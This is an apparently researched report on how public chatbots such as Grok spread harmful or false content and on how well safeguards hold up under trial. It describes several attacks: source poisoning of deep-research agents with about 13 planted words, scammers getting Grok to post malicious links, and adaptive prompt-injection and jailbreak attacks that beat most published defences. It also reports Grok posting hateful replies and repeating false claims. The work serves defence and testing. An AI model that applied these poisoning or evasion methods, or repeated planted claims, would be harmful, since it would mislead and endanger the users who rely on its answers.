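### What the samples add to case reports

Large samples can show how common a failure is in ordinary use, or at least give a lower bound. Toxic language was rare in Grok's text in 2025, but sexualised images made up a large part of its image output that winter.

Reporters tend to write about celebrities and politicians, but large samples also reveal victims who never make the news. Fontana and colleagues found many private individuals among the targets. Because they sampled every day, they could also show that the abuse continued for weeks after X had announced a fix.

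Case reports are still better than large samples for studying short outbreaks of harmful posts. The July 2025 posts were probably Grok's most serious failure in text that year, but they barely show up in a sample spread over seven months. An average of 0.09% could reflect occasional swearing throughout the period, or months with almost no harmful posts and one day with many.

Like case reports, these samples don't give an attack success rate. Fontana and colleagues looked only at conversations in which Grok made an image, so any request that it refused in words or ignored is missing. Grok's safeguards would have been nearly useless if it had fulfilled 1,526 of 2,000 abusive requests, but would have stopped about 99% if it had fulfilled 1,526 of 150,000. The published rate would be about 3% in both cases. xAI could calculate the success rate from its logs, but outsiders have little access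 to such data. Before they began collecting their sample, Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the European Union's rules for researchers, and X refused.

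## Misleading answers: planted sources and effects on readers

Counts of toxic text and sexualised images do not include polite but false replies, such as a wrong report that a harbour bridge is closing. The person who asked may pass the report on in good faith. The falsehood may come from someone who has never written to the bot.

### How a planted page becomes an answer

Suppose a ferry company wants people to think that the harbour bridge is unsafe.

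1. Somebody at the company adds a comment to a local forum, claiming that inspectors have found cracks in the bridge.
2. A user asks a public chatbot whether the bridge is safe, and the bot's software runs a web search.
3. The search engine returns the forum page because the comment closely matches the question. The software copies the page, or a short extract from it, into the context.
4. The model writes its answer from the context and replies that inspectors have found cracks.

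Anyone reading the forum can see that an anonymous stranger made the claim, but someone who reads only the bot's reply often can't. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined Grok's answers to X users who asked in January and February 2026 whether a post was true. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence.

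Unlike an indirect prompt injection, the comment about cracks contains no instructions for the model. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages therefore won't solve the problem, because a bot that searches the web is supposed to use the information in them.

A model can also learn a false claim during training, if the developer's training data includes the planted page. It may then repeat the claim without searching. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* warns that citations are lost at this stage, so readers have no source to check. Once a forum deletes the planted comment and search engines update their records, the bot can no longer retrieve it, but the deletion doesn't change a model that has already learned the claim. An operator can often tell whether a false claim came from training or from search by asking the same question with search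 switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page.

Planted sources work best on subjects about which little else has been written. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. No accurate page on the subject existed to contradict the article, whereas a false claim about a famous bridge would have to compete with news reports and official notices.

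### Thirteen words in a search result

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured how little text an attacker needs to poison deep-research agents. These programs answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included antivirus software, cancelling a broadband contract and Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas.

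Searches kept returning the same user-written pages, however the question was worded. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. An attacker therefore only needs to work out which pages the searches keep finding, not what people will ask.

To run the attack, the researchers placed their own software between the agent and the search engine. Whenever the search returned a chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the extract, recommending something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca. They posted nothing on the real web. The agent could recommend the invented item only if the search returned the altered extract, so the overall success rate is the chance of that multiplied by the chance that the agent then used the extract.

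| System | Search returned the planted text | Report named the invented item, once returned | Report named it, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column of percentages. An attacker would care more about the last column, where the percentages are still high for a single altered page.

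How often the planted text worked depended on the topic. When the search returned it, the agents named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the agents still named the invented item in 18% to 31% of all reports.

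404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the result as a way to manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers did not run the attack on those products, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web. Instead, they counted how often the products' reports cited user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 in reports by OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's system may be much harder to attack this way, although it might also read pages it doesn't cite.

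The set-up also favoured the attacker. The researchers chose their target pages after seeing what the agents retrieved, and in the 13-word test they assumed that the search engine would include the new words in its extract. A real attacker can't count on either, and a moderator might delete the comment before an agent reads it. The open systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

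Even so, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements, many of them lacking good evidence, and the agent named a non-existent compound in 46 reports. According to *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026), Reddit responded that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove that a human runs them.

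The planted text was hard to filter out. A common defence looks for garbled wording, but the planted recommendations were more fluent than ordinary comments, so it would have removed the genuine ones. Blocking all user-written sites stopped the attack and lowered a quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, the researchers doubt that this score captures the loss of first-hand experience, which people often search forums to find.

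### Campaigns aimed at chatbots

Governments and their contractors plant material on a much larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mainly to influence chatbots. In August 2025, researchers asked chatbots about a Moldovan politician's supposed insult to Moldovans, which came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. The links suggest that those bots retrieved the false story, though some may also have learned it in training.

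A more recent campaign used a fake American think tank. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its website published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports in two days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These figures don't show how many chatbot answers changed.

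### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run the longest series of tests of whether chatbots repeat such stories. In each audit, its staff choose ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to 10 or 11 chatbots in three ways, for a total of 300 or 330 answers. The three prompts are a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request to write something based on it.

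NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Individual results varied widely. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) gives 57% for Inflection's Pi and 47% for Perplexity. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives an overall rate of more than 28% for that month. NewsGuard audited the chatbots again in May, but its public summary, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), doesn't include an overall rate.

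Whether the reported rise in false answers between 2024 and 2025 means chatbots got worse depends on how one counts refusals. In August 2024, chatbots often declined to answer questions about the news. If a refusal counts as a failure, NewsGuard's figures show that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. A chatbot that stops refusing can give both more correct answers and more false ones, and whether that is better depends on how much harm a false answer does.

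The small number of claims also makes the results unstable. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the score, so one that fools every chatbot adds ten percentage points to the failure rate. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate of 25%, down from 40% a month earlier. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so the choice of claims probably explains much of the change.

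NewsGuard picks claims that are already circulating, and a third of its prompts are deliberate attempts at misuse, so its rates don't measure how often a chatbot gives ordinary users false answers. NewsGuard also sells data on the reliability of news sources, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The audits are more useful for comparing chatbots on the same claims, or for finding examples to investigate.

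NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test that also compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half were leading, and none made a malicious request. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

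The chatbots also left the falsehood unchallenged less often than search results did, even though the test was fairly generous to the search engines. A whole page of results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links. In one such answer, cited by NPR, Meta AI presented an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, so a reader who stopped earlier would have been misled.

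These tests mostly took place in private chats. NewsGuard found a public example in June 2025, when people claimed that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim when asked, and the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity also publicly told users who asked for a fact-check that it was true.

### A malicious link under Grok's name

In September 2025, Nati Tal, a researcher at the security company Guardio, described how scammers got Grok to publish their links. They paid X to promote video posts, often with sexual content as bait, and put the link in a small field under the video that names its source, rather than in the main text, where X's checks might have caught it. An account, probably belonging to the same people, then asked Grok where the video came from. Grok read the field and posted the address as a clickable link. Some of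 the links led to fake security checks and software that steals personal data.

The attack did not require anyone to override Grok's instructions or give it a false page. Grok's reply could even be literally correct, since the field did give that address as the source. The harm arose because X's own assistant lent credibility to a link that users might have distrusted in an advertisement. An operator can reduce this risk even if the model does not recognise the trick. It can check every address in a reply against lists of malicious sites, or prevent the bot from posting clickable links from unknown accounts.

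### How often Grok's public fact-checks are right

Trusting the bot can also help people when its answer is correct. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was probably wrong.

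The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's public replies agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0%. A September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren summarise, used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Much of Grok's disagreement with the fact-checkers may therefore come from claims that are hard to settle.

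Wack and Warren studied 47,899 later requests and found that, among the posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. They checked a sample of its verdicts against Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but two bots that search the same web can repeat the same planted page.

Grok does worst on very recent events and pictures, where reliable reports may not exist yet. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one, Grok identified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as a missile attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate. It also reached the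 models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI and Google objected that this doesn't reflect what most people use.

After publishing, Full Fact asked the models again. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself, and Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's work when they corrected other errors. Some mistakes persisted, and Grok replaced a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with the false statement that he wasn't the mayor. Google said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the bot could already have found the published corrections.

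Search can therefore supply a correction in the same way it supplies a planted falsehood. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that 15 models performed poorly on more than 6,000 political claims until researchers gave them selected evidence. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 war in Iran, Grok missed some faked material but correctly cited fact-checkers on other claims.

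### Whether the replies change beliefs

Renault and colleagues tested how chatbot fact-checks affect readers' beliefs in a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Seeing a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew Grok had written it, but not when they knew Perplexity had.

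A chatbot's wrong verdicts can also change what people believe. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed participants 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks by humans. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot's mistake can mislead readers, but the study tested an older model, and people may pay more attention in a survey than on a social network.

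People may also change what they share. LSE USAPP's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes an experiment that showed people invented posts, most of them false, with either no fact-check or one of several kinds, assigned at random. AI fact-checks looked promising for Republicans, who are often harder to reach with corrections. None of these experiments measured beliefs in a real thread, where other users may dispute the bot's answer or post a joke below it.

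### Corrections and personal attacks

Some people may prefer to have Grok correct a stranger because doing it themselves invites abuse. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok. Each group had ten corrections on each of five subjects, such as vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the person who made them, compared with none of those that involved Grok.

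A hundred replies are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large gap. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between about 58% and 83% for similar human corrections and below about 7% for Grok-mediated ones. The sample is far too small to show that attacks never happen.

The study also can't show that Grok caused the difference. Caramancion observed existing replies rather than assigning people to one method or the other, so those who called on Grok may have been more polite or joined calmer threads. The Grok group included users who only asked whether a claim was true, which gives an opponent less to attack than directly contradicting the claim.

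The selection rules may have widened the gap further. The sample included only corrections that received at least one reply. When people wrote their own corrections, that reply usually had to come from someone else in the argument. Grok normally answers requests, and its answer could have been enough for a correction to qualify even if no human responded. The rule also means that the 72% applies only to corrections that got a response, and many get none. A stronger study would randomly assign volunteers to correct similar posts themselves or through Grok, then count only replies from people. It would also have to check whether the corrections were accurate, because a thread without insults is no benefit if Grok gets the facts wrong.

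### What is known about the net effect

Nobody has measured whether public chatbots leave readers better or worse informed overall. Correct answers appear to be more common than false ones in most tests, and they arrive quickly. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok answered after a median of 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts users asked Grok about displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok can also confirm that a doubted post is accurate. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the same set were accurate, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear publicly.

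A bot that usually answers correctly can still mislead readers as much as it corrects them if its wrong answers are read more widely. Suppose a bot gives 80 correct verdicts and 20 wrong ones, and each verdict shifts a reader's belief by the same amount. If every verdict has the same number of readers, the bot corrects four times as much as it misleads. If each wrong verdict has four times as many readers as each correct one, the two effects cancel out. Grok's most-read replies reach far more people than its typical ones, but no one has compared the audiences of its correct and incorrect answers.

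Grok may also replace other sources of correction. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to predict how Community Notes would have developed without it. Indicator reports that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the prediction in the three months after the launch. Other changes at X could have contributed. If Grok caused the drop, some of its correct answers replaced corrections that people would otherwise have written, and fewer people are now likely to notice when an attacker fools Grok.

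X could measure much of this by briefly hiding Grok's replies from a random group of users, then comparing what the two groups believe and share. Outside researchers can't run that experiment, because only X controls who sees each reply.

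## How well safeguards hold in controlled trials

Anyone with access to a language model can attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers did this to test most of the safeguards an operator might use. They mostly studied private assistants and agents, so their attack success rates apply only roughly to public chatbots.

### Training a model to rank instructions

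A model that has learned to rank instructions follows a stranger's instruction only where it is compatible with the operator's. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule precisely. The allowed replies are first limited to those that obey the highest-ranking instruction. Each lower instruction, in order of rank, then narrows that set to the replies that also obey it. If an instruction would leave no replies, it is ignored.

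Suppose the operator of a bridge information bot forbids insults. If a user asks for the reopening date in rhyme, the bot writes a polite rhyme, which satisfies both instructions. But if the user asks for an insult to the mayor, the two instructions conflict and the bot refuses.

Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2024. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI applied a newer version to the model GPT-5-Mini, using simple rules that a short program can check, such as not swearing or revealing a PIN. For each rule, a second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised them each time they failed. The researchers then trained GPT-5-Mini on the results. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

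OpenAI tested the trained model by paying 127 people to attack it adaptively. Those who got it to break a given rule shared a bonus, usually $510.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

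Training cut the attackers' success by about two-thirds, even though they made more attempts. It increased over-refusal only slightly, with the score on a separate set of harmless requests falling from 91% to 90%. Over-refusal stayed low because the training included harmless requests that looked forbidden. When the researchers left these out, the average score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

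A model meant to rank instructions by priority may miss an instruction, notice it but rank it wrongly, or reason correctly and still write a forbidden reply, according to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026). Ranking also can't help when nothing conflicts, as when xAI instructed its chatbot to match a thread's tone, or when a planted page contains a false claim.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, sets the demanding target that nothing a user writes should be able to switch off a model's safety behaviour or redefine its role. A public chatbot that met this target would be much harder to lead into the kind of role-play that preceded many of Grok's toxic replies, but it might also refuse harmless role-play, such as talking like a pirate.

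### Marking untrusted text

An operator that can't retrain a model can still mark where each piece of text comes from. For example, the software might put special symbols around a retrieved page and tell the model that nothing between them is an instruction. A related method repeats the real task after the outside text.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks against both methods. When they used a program that kept revising its attacks, the rate rose above 95% for each. A mark is just more text, so it works only if the model follows the instruction to respect it.

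Marking can make a model's answers worse, although it doesn't block any requests. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the operator's instructions made the original GPT-5-Mini harder to attack but slightly reduced its general ability. After they trained the model to rank instructions, additions of this kind gave little extra protection and reduced its general ability more, and some made it easier to attack.

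### Why adaptive attackers do better

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

Trials from 2026 show that the gap remains. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on small models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cover web-browsing agents. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers jailbreaks of three recent Claude models.

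| Trial | Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Marking text or repeating the task | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| He and colleagues | Seven defences on one small model, average of the worst results | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Seven models | 0.49% to 4.00% | 30.66% to 95.41% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | SnapGuard, one of several defences | 15.9% | 80.6% |
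| *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* | Three Claude models | Near zero for two of the three | 5% to 9% |

The fixed sets of attacks used in trials are usually old, and developers may have trained a defence on them or similar ones. A study by He and colleagues found that the defences it tested all looked for signs of a known attack. An attacker can keep the same aim and change the wording until those signs disappear.

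Extra attempts alone also raise the success rate. In *BrowseSafe++*, the adaptive attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task. The original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks, and 64 independent attempts at that rate would succeed on about 27% of them. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 65%, so revising the attacks mattered as well as repeating them. The comparison by He and colleagues exaggerates the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for a different reason. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable.

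How often attacks succeed also depends on the attacker's aim. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks got Claude Sonnet 5 to give the attacker's chosen answer on 41% of the relevant tasks, but to change something in an application on only 8%. The first figure is more relevant to a public chatbot, because its answers are published.

The defence built by He and colleagues trains the model to check, before each step, whether that step serves the user's request. It kept the success rate of all six kinds of adaptive attack they tried below 10%. However, it assumes that the user is honest. That makes sense for an assistant reading a hostile web page, but the user of a public chatbot is often the attacker. The defence also needs independent testing, since most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their creators' tests.

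### Input and output filters

An input filter checks text before the model reads it. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send messages against its user's wishes. Detectors stopped many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the most thoroughly tested filters. Anthropic trains them on large numbers of artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which an output filter checked the reply as the model wrote it and an input filter looked for attempts to get around the output filter. Anthropic says this version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. When the company offered rewards for breaking it, people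 found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests.

Some attacks succeeded because the output filter checked the reply without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that checks both together. Attackers found 2 serious breaks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. The new filter required a lot of computation, so a later version starts with a probe, a check that needs little extra computation because it uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the full classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one serious break in about 198,000 attempts. In a month-long trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of queries.

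One break is too few to show that the cheaper version is also safer, but its low flag rate would matter to an operator that posts many replies. Grok posted roughly 13,000 replies an hour in autumn 2025. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.38% of them would stop about 1,200 harmless replies a day, compared with about 160 at 0.05%.

Operators of public chatbots should expect harmful posts more often than once in 198,000 attempts, however. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious break only if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whereas a single slur is a failure for a public chatbot. Developers also protect other subjects less well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on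 other harms. According to the speaker, this is why a model can look robust in its developer's report and then produce toxic posts that spread on Twitter.

Developers can make a filter stricter by also blocking requests that come close to the forbidden area, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 with filters that pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, on average in less than 5% of sessions. At launch, the filters covered almost all of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that more detailed rules and a retrained classifier had cut such switches by about 85%.

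A filter's high success rate may also apply to only one known attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new Fable 5 filter blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The filter is useful against people who copy that technique, but this result doesn't show how well it would block new ones.

### Competitions and government tests

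Public competitions show what large numbers of motivated attackers can do. In the one Nasr and colleagues held, more than 500 participants together succeeded on every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded on none. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people broke all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition, and that the organisers kept 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark. Participants adapted those attacks to the models of the time, so a tester who reuses them on a newer model is again using fixed attacks.

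The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported 62,000 vulnerabilities from a competition it ran with Gray Swan. That total depends on how many people took part and how long they tried, so the effort an attack takes is more informative. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and in February 2026 it presented an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems.

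More capable models are not necessarily much harder to attack. In the institute's data, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and the developer's effort mattered more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found none for less than $14,000 against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures, which show that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. None of these tests measured slurs or false accusations, on which a well-protected model may do much worse.

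### When layers fail together

Operators often combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a model fails on 2% of attacks and an output filter misses 5% of those failures. In 100,000 attacks, the model produces 2,000 harmful replies and the filter lets 100 of them through, so 0.1% of attacks lead to a harmful public reply.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. The filter's 5% miss rate often comes from a separate test on ordinary harmful replies, and the filter may do worse on the replies that got past the model. Suppose one disguise defeats both layers and accounts for half of the model's 2,000 failures. The filter misses all 1,000 of those and 5% of the other 1,000, so 1,050 replies get through. That is a rate of 1.05%, more than ten times the original estimate. If the disguise accounts for all 2,000 failures, the rate is 2% and the filter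 has added nothing. Copying on a social network can raise the rate further.

Guo and colleagues tested two closely related layers, with an output monitor that was the same model as the one it checked. The monitor reduced the attackers' success from 11.7% of tasks (31 successes) to 7.1% (19), a cut of about 39%, compared with 95% in the example above. With so few successes, even this difference could be partly chance.

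Different models can share weaknesses too. In *BrowseSafe++*, the researchers adapted their attacks to each of the seven models separately, yet on 27.73% of tasks the attacks succeeded against all seven. If the models had failed independently, that figure would have been at most about 13%. A filter built on another company's model may therefore add less protection than its own test results suggest.

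Safeguards work better together when they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier combined with the probe stopped more attacks than two classifiers did. The probe's scores also overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues for detectors that work by separate mechanisms, because an attacker then has to evade all of them. Most operators can't see inside the model they use, but they can check, for example, whether a reply contains a link or whether fifty accounts have just sent the same request.

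### Limits built into the application

Ordinary software around a model can restrict what the bot posts, even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. There seem to be no published trials of such limits on a public chatbot, so the argument for them relies on how they work, past incidents and arithmetic.

With fixed reply templates, staff write every possible reply and the model only chooses among them. A bot that reports on a bridge might have three: the bridge is open, the bridge is closed, or its status is unknown. Nobody can make the bot post a slur, because no template contains one. But somebody who plants a false page can still make it choose the wrong template and post something misleading. The bot also can't answer any other question, which is an extreme form of over-refusal. An operator could limit this problem by using templates only for risky subjects, such as elections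 or recent deaths.

A ban on repeating user text would have stopped Tay's repeat command and Grok's copying of profile text in August 2026. To enforce the ban, software compares each reply with everything users have supplied and blocks long runs of matching words. This wouldn't have caught the ciphers of spring 2025, because a decoded slur doesn't match the scrambled letters. The ban could also stop a bot from quoting the claim it is checking, unless the operator allows short quotations.

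Human approval before posting suits a small bot. One person who spends 30 seconds on each reply can check 50 replies in 25 minutes, but users have to wait until that person is on duty. At 13,000 replies an hour, Grok would need about 108 people checking at all times. If a filter sent only 1% of replies for approval, one or two people could keep up, but they would never see harmful replies that the filter passed.

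Rate limits, which restrict how many requests an account can send, do more against persistent individuals than against crowds. Each attempt against Guo and colleagues' trained model had a 0.4% chance of success. At that rate, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and about a 2% chance in five. But if 1,000 accounts make five attempts each, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Rate limits can still be worthwhile, since repeat requesters accounted for more than half of the confirmed sexualised images in the early 2026 sample of Grok's posts.

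An off switch can limit how many bad posts a chatbot makes, but it can't prevent the first one. In July 2025, Grok apparently kept posting for at least three hours after xAI had noticed its hateful replies. If bad posts appear at a steady rate, switching the bot off after ten minutes instead of three hours would prevent about 94% of them. The switch has to work from outside the model, and somebody on duty needs the authority to use it. The warning can come from something other than the replies, as when Fullpath shut down the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot after an automated alert about unusual traffic.

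## How to test a public chatbot before release

An operator can find out whether its filters, limits and off switch work before any stranger uses the bot. The basic method is older than today's chatbots. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, built a classifier to detect offensive messages and asked people to write offensive messages that it would wrongly pass as safe. They retrained it on those messages, then repeated the cycle. For a public chatbot, the procedure has nine steps:

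1. Write down which replies the bot must not post, with borderline examples.
2. List the likely attackers and what each of them wants.
3. List every channel through which text reaches the model.
4. Choose the test inputs.
5. Run them through the whole application.
6. Grade the replies.
7. Fix what failed.
8. Run all the tests again, both now and after every later change of model, system prompt or data source.
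9. Release the bot in stages.

Suppose a company called Marram Rail runs trains in Wales and wants a bot to answer passengers on a social network in English and Welsh. People will tag the bot to ask about delays, refunds and lost property. The company and its figures are invented.

### Writing down what the bot must not post

Testers who haven't agreed on what counts as a failure will grade the same reply differently. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) did not define "harmful" when they paid 324 people to attack Anthropic's early models. Three reviewers later rated the success of each of 1,000 attacks, and often disagreed with each other and with the attacker. Agreement among the four was 0.32, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success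 or failure.

Marram's staff write rules for six kinds of harm. Next to each forbidden reply they put a permitted one that looks similar.

| Kind of harm | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Insulting a passenger or a group of people | Explaining that staff can remove passengers who shout racist abuse |
| False accusations | Stating without evidence that a named driver was drunk | Confirming that an official inquiry into a crash has begun |
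| False travel information | Announcing a cancellation that never happened | Saying that the bot can't confirm a rumoured cancellation |
| Encouraging danger | Suggesting a short cut across the tracks | Explaining how to report a person on the tracks |
| Personal data | Posting a passenger's booking details | Giving the press office's phone number |
| Scam links and false offers | Linking to a fake refund site | Linking to the company's own refund form |

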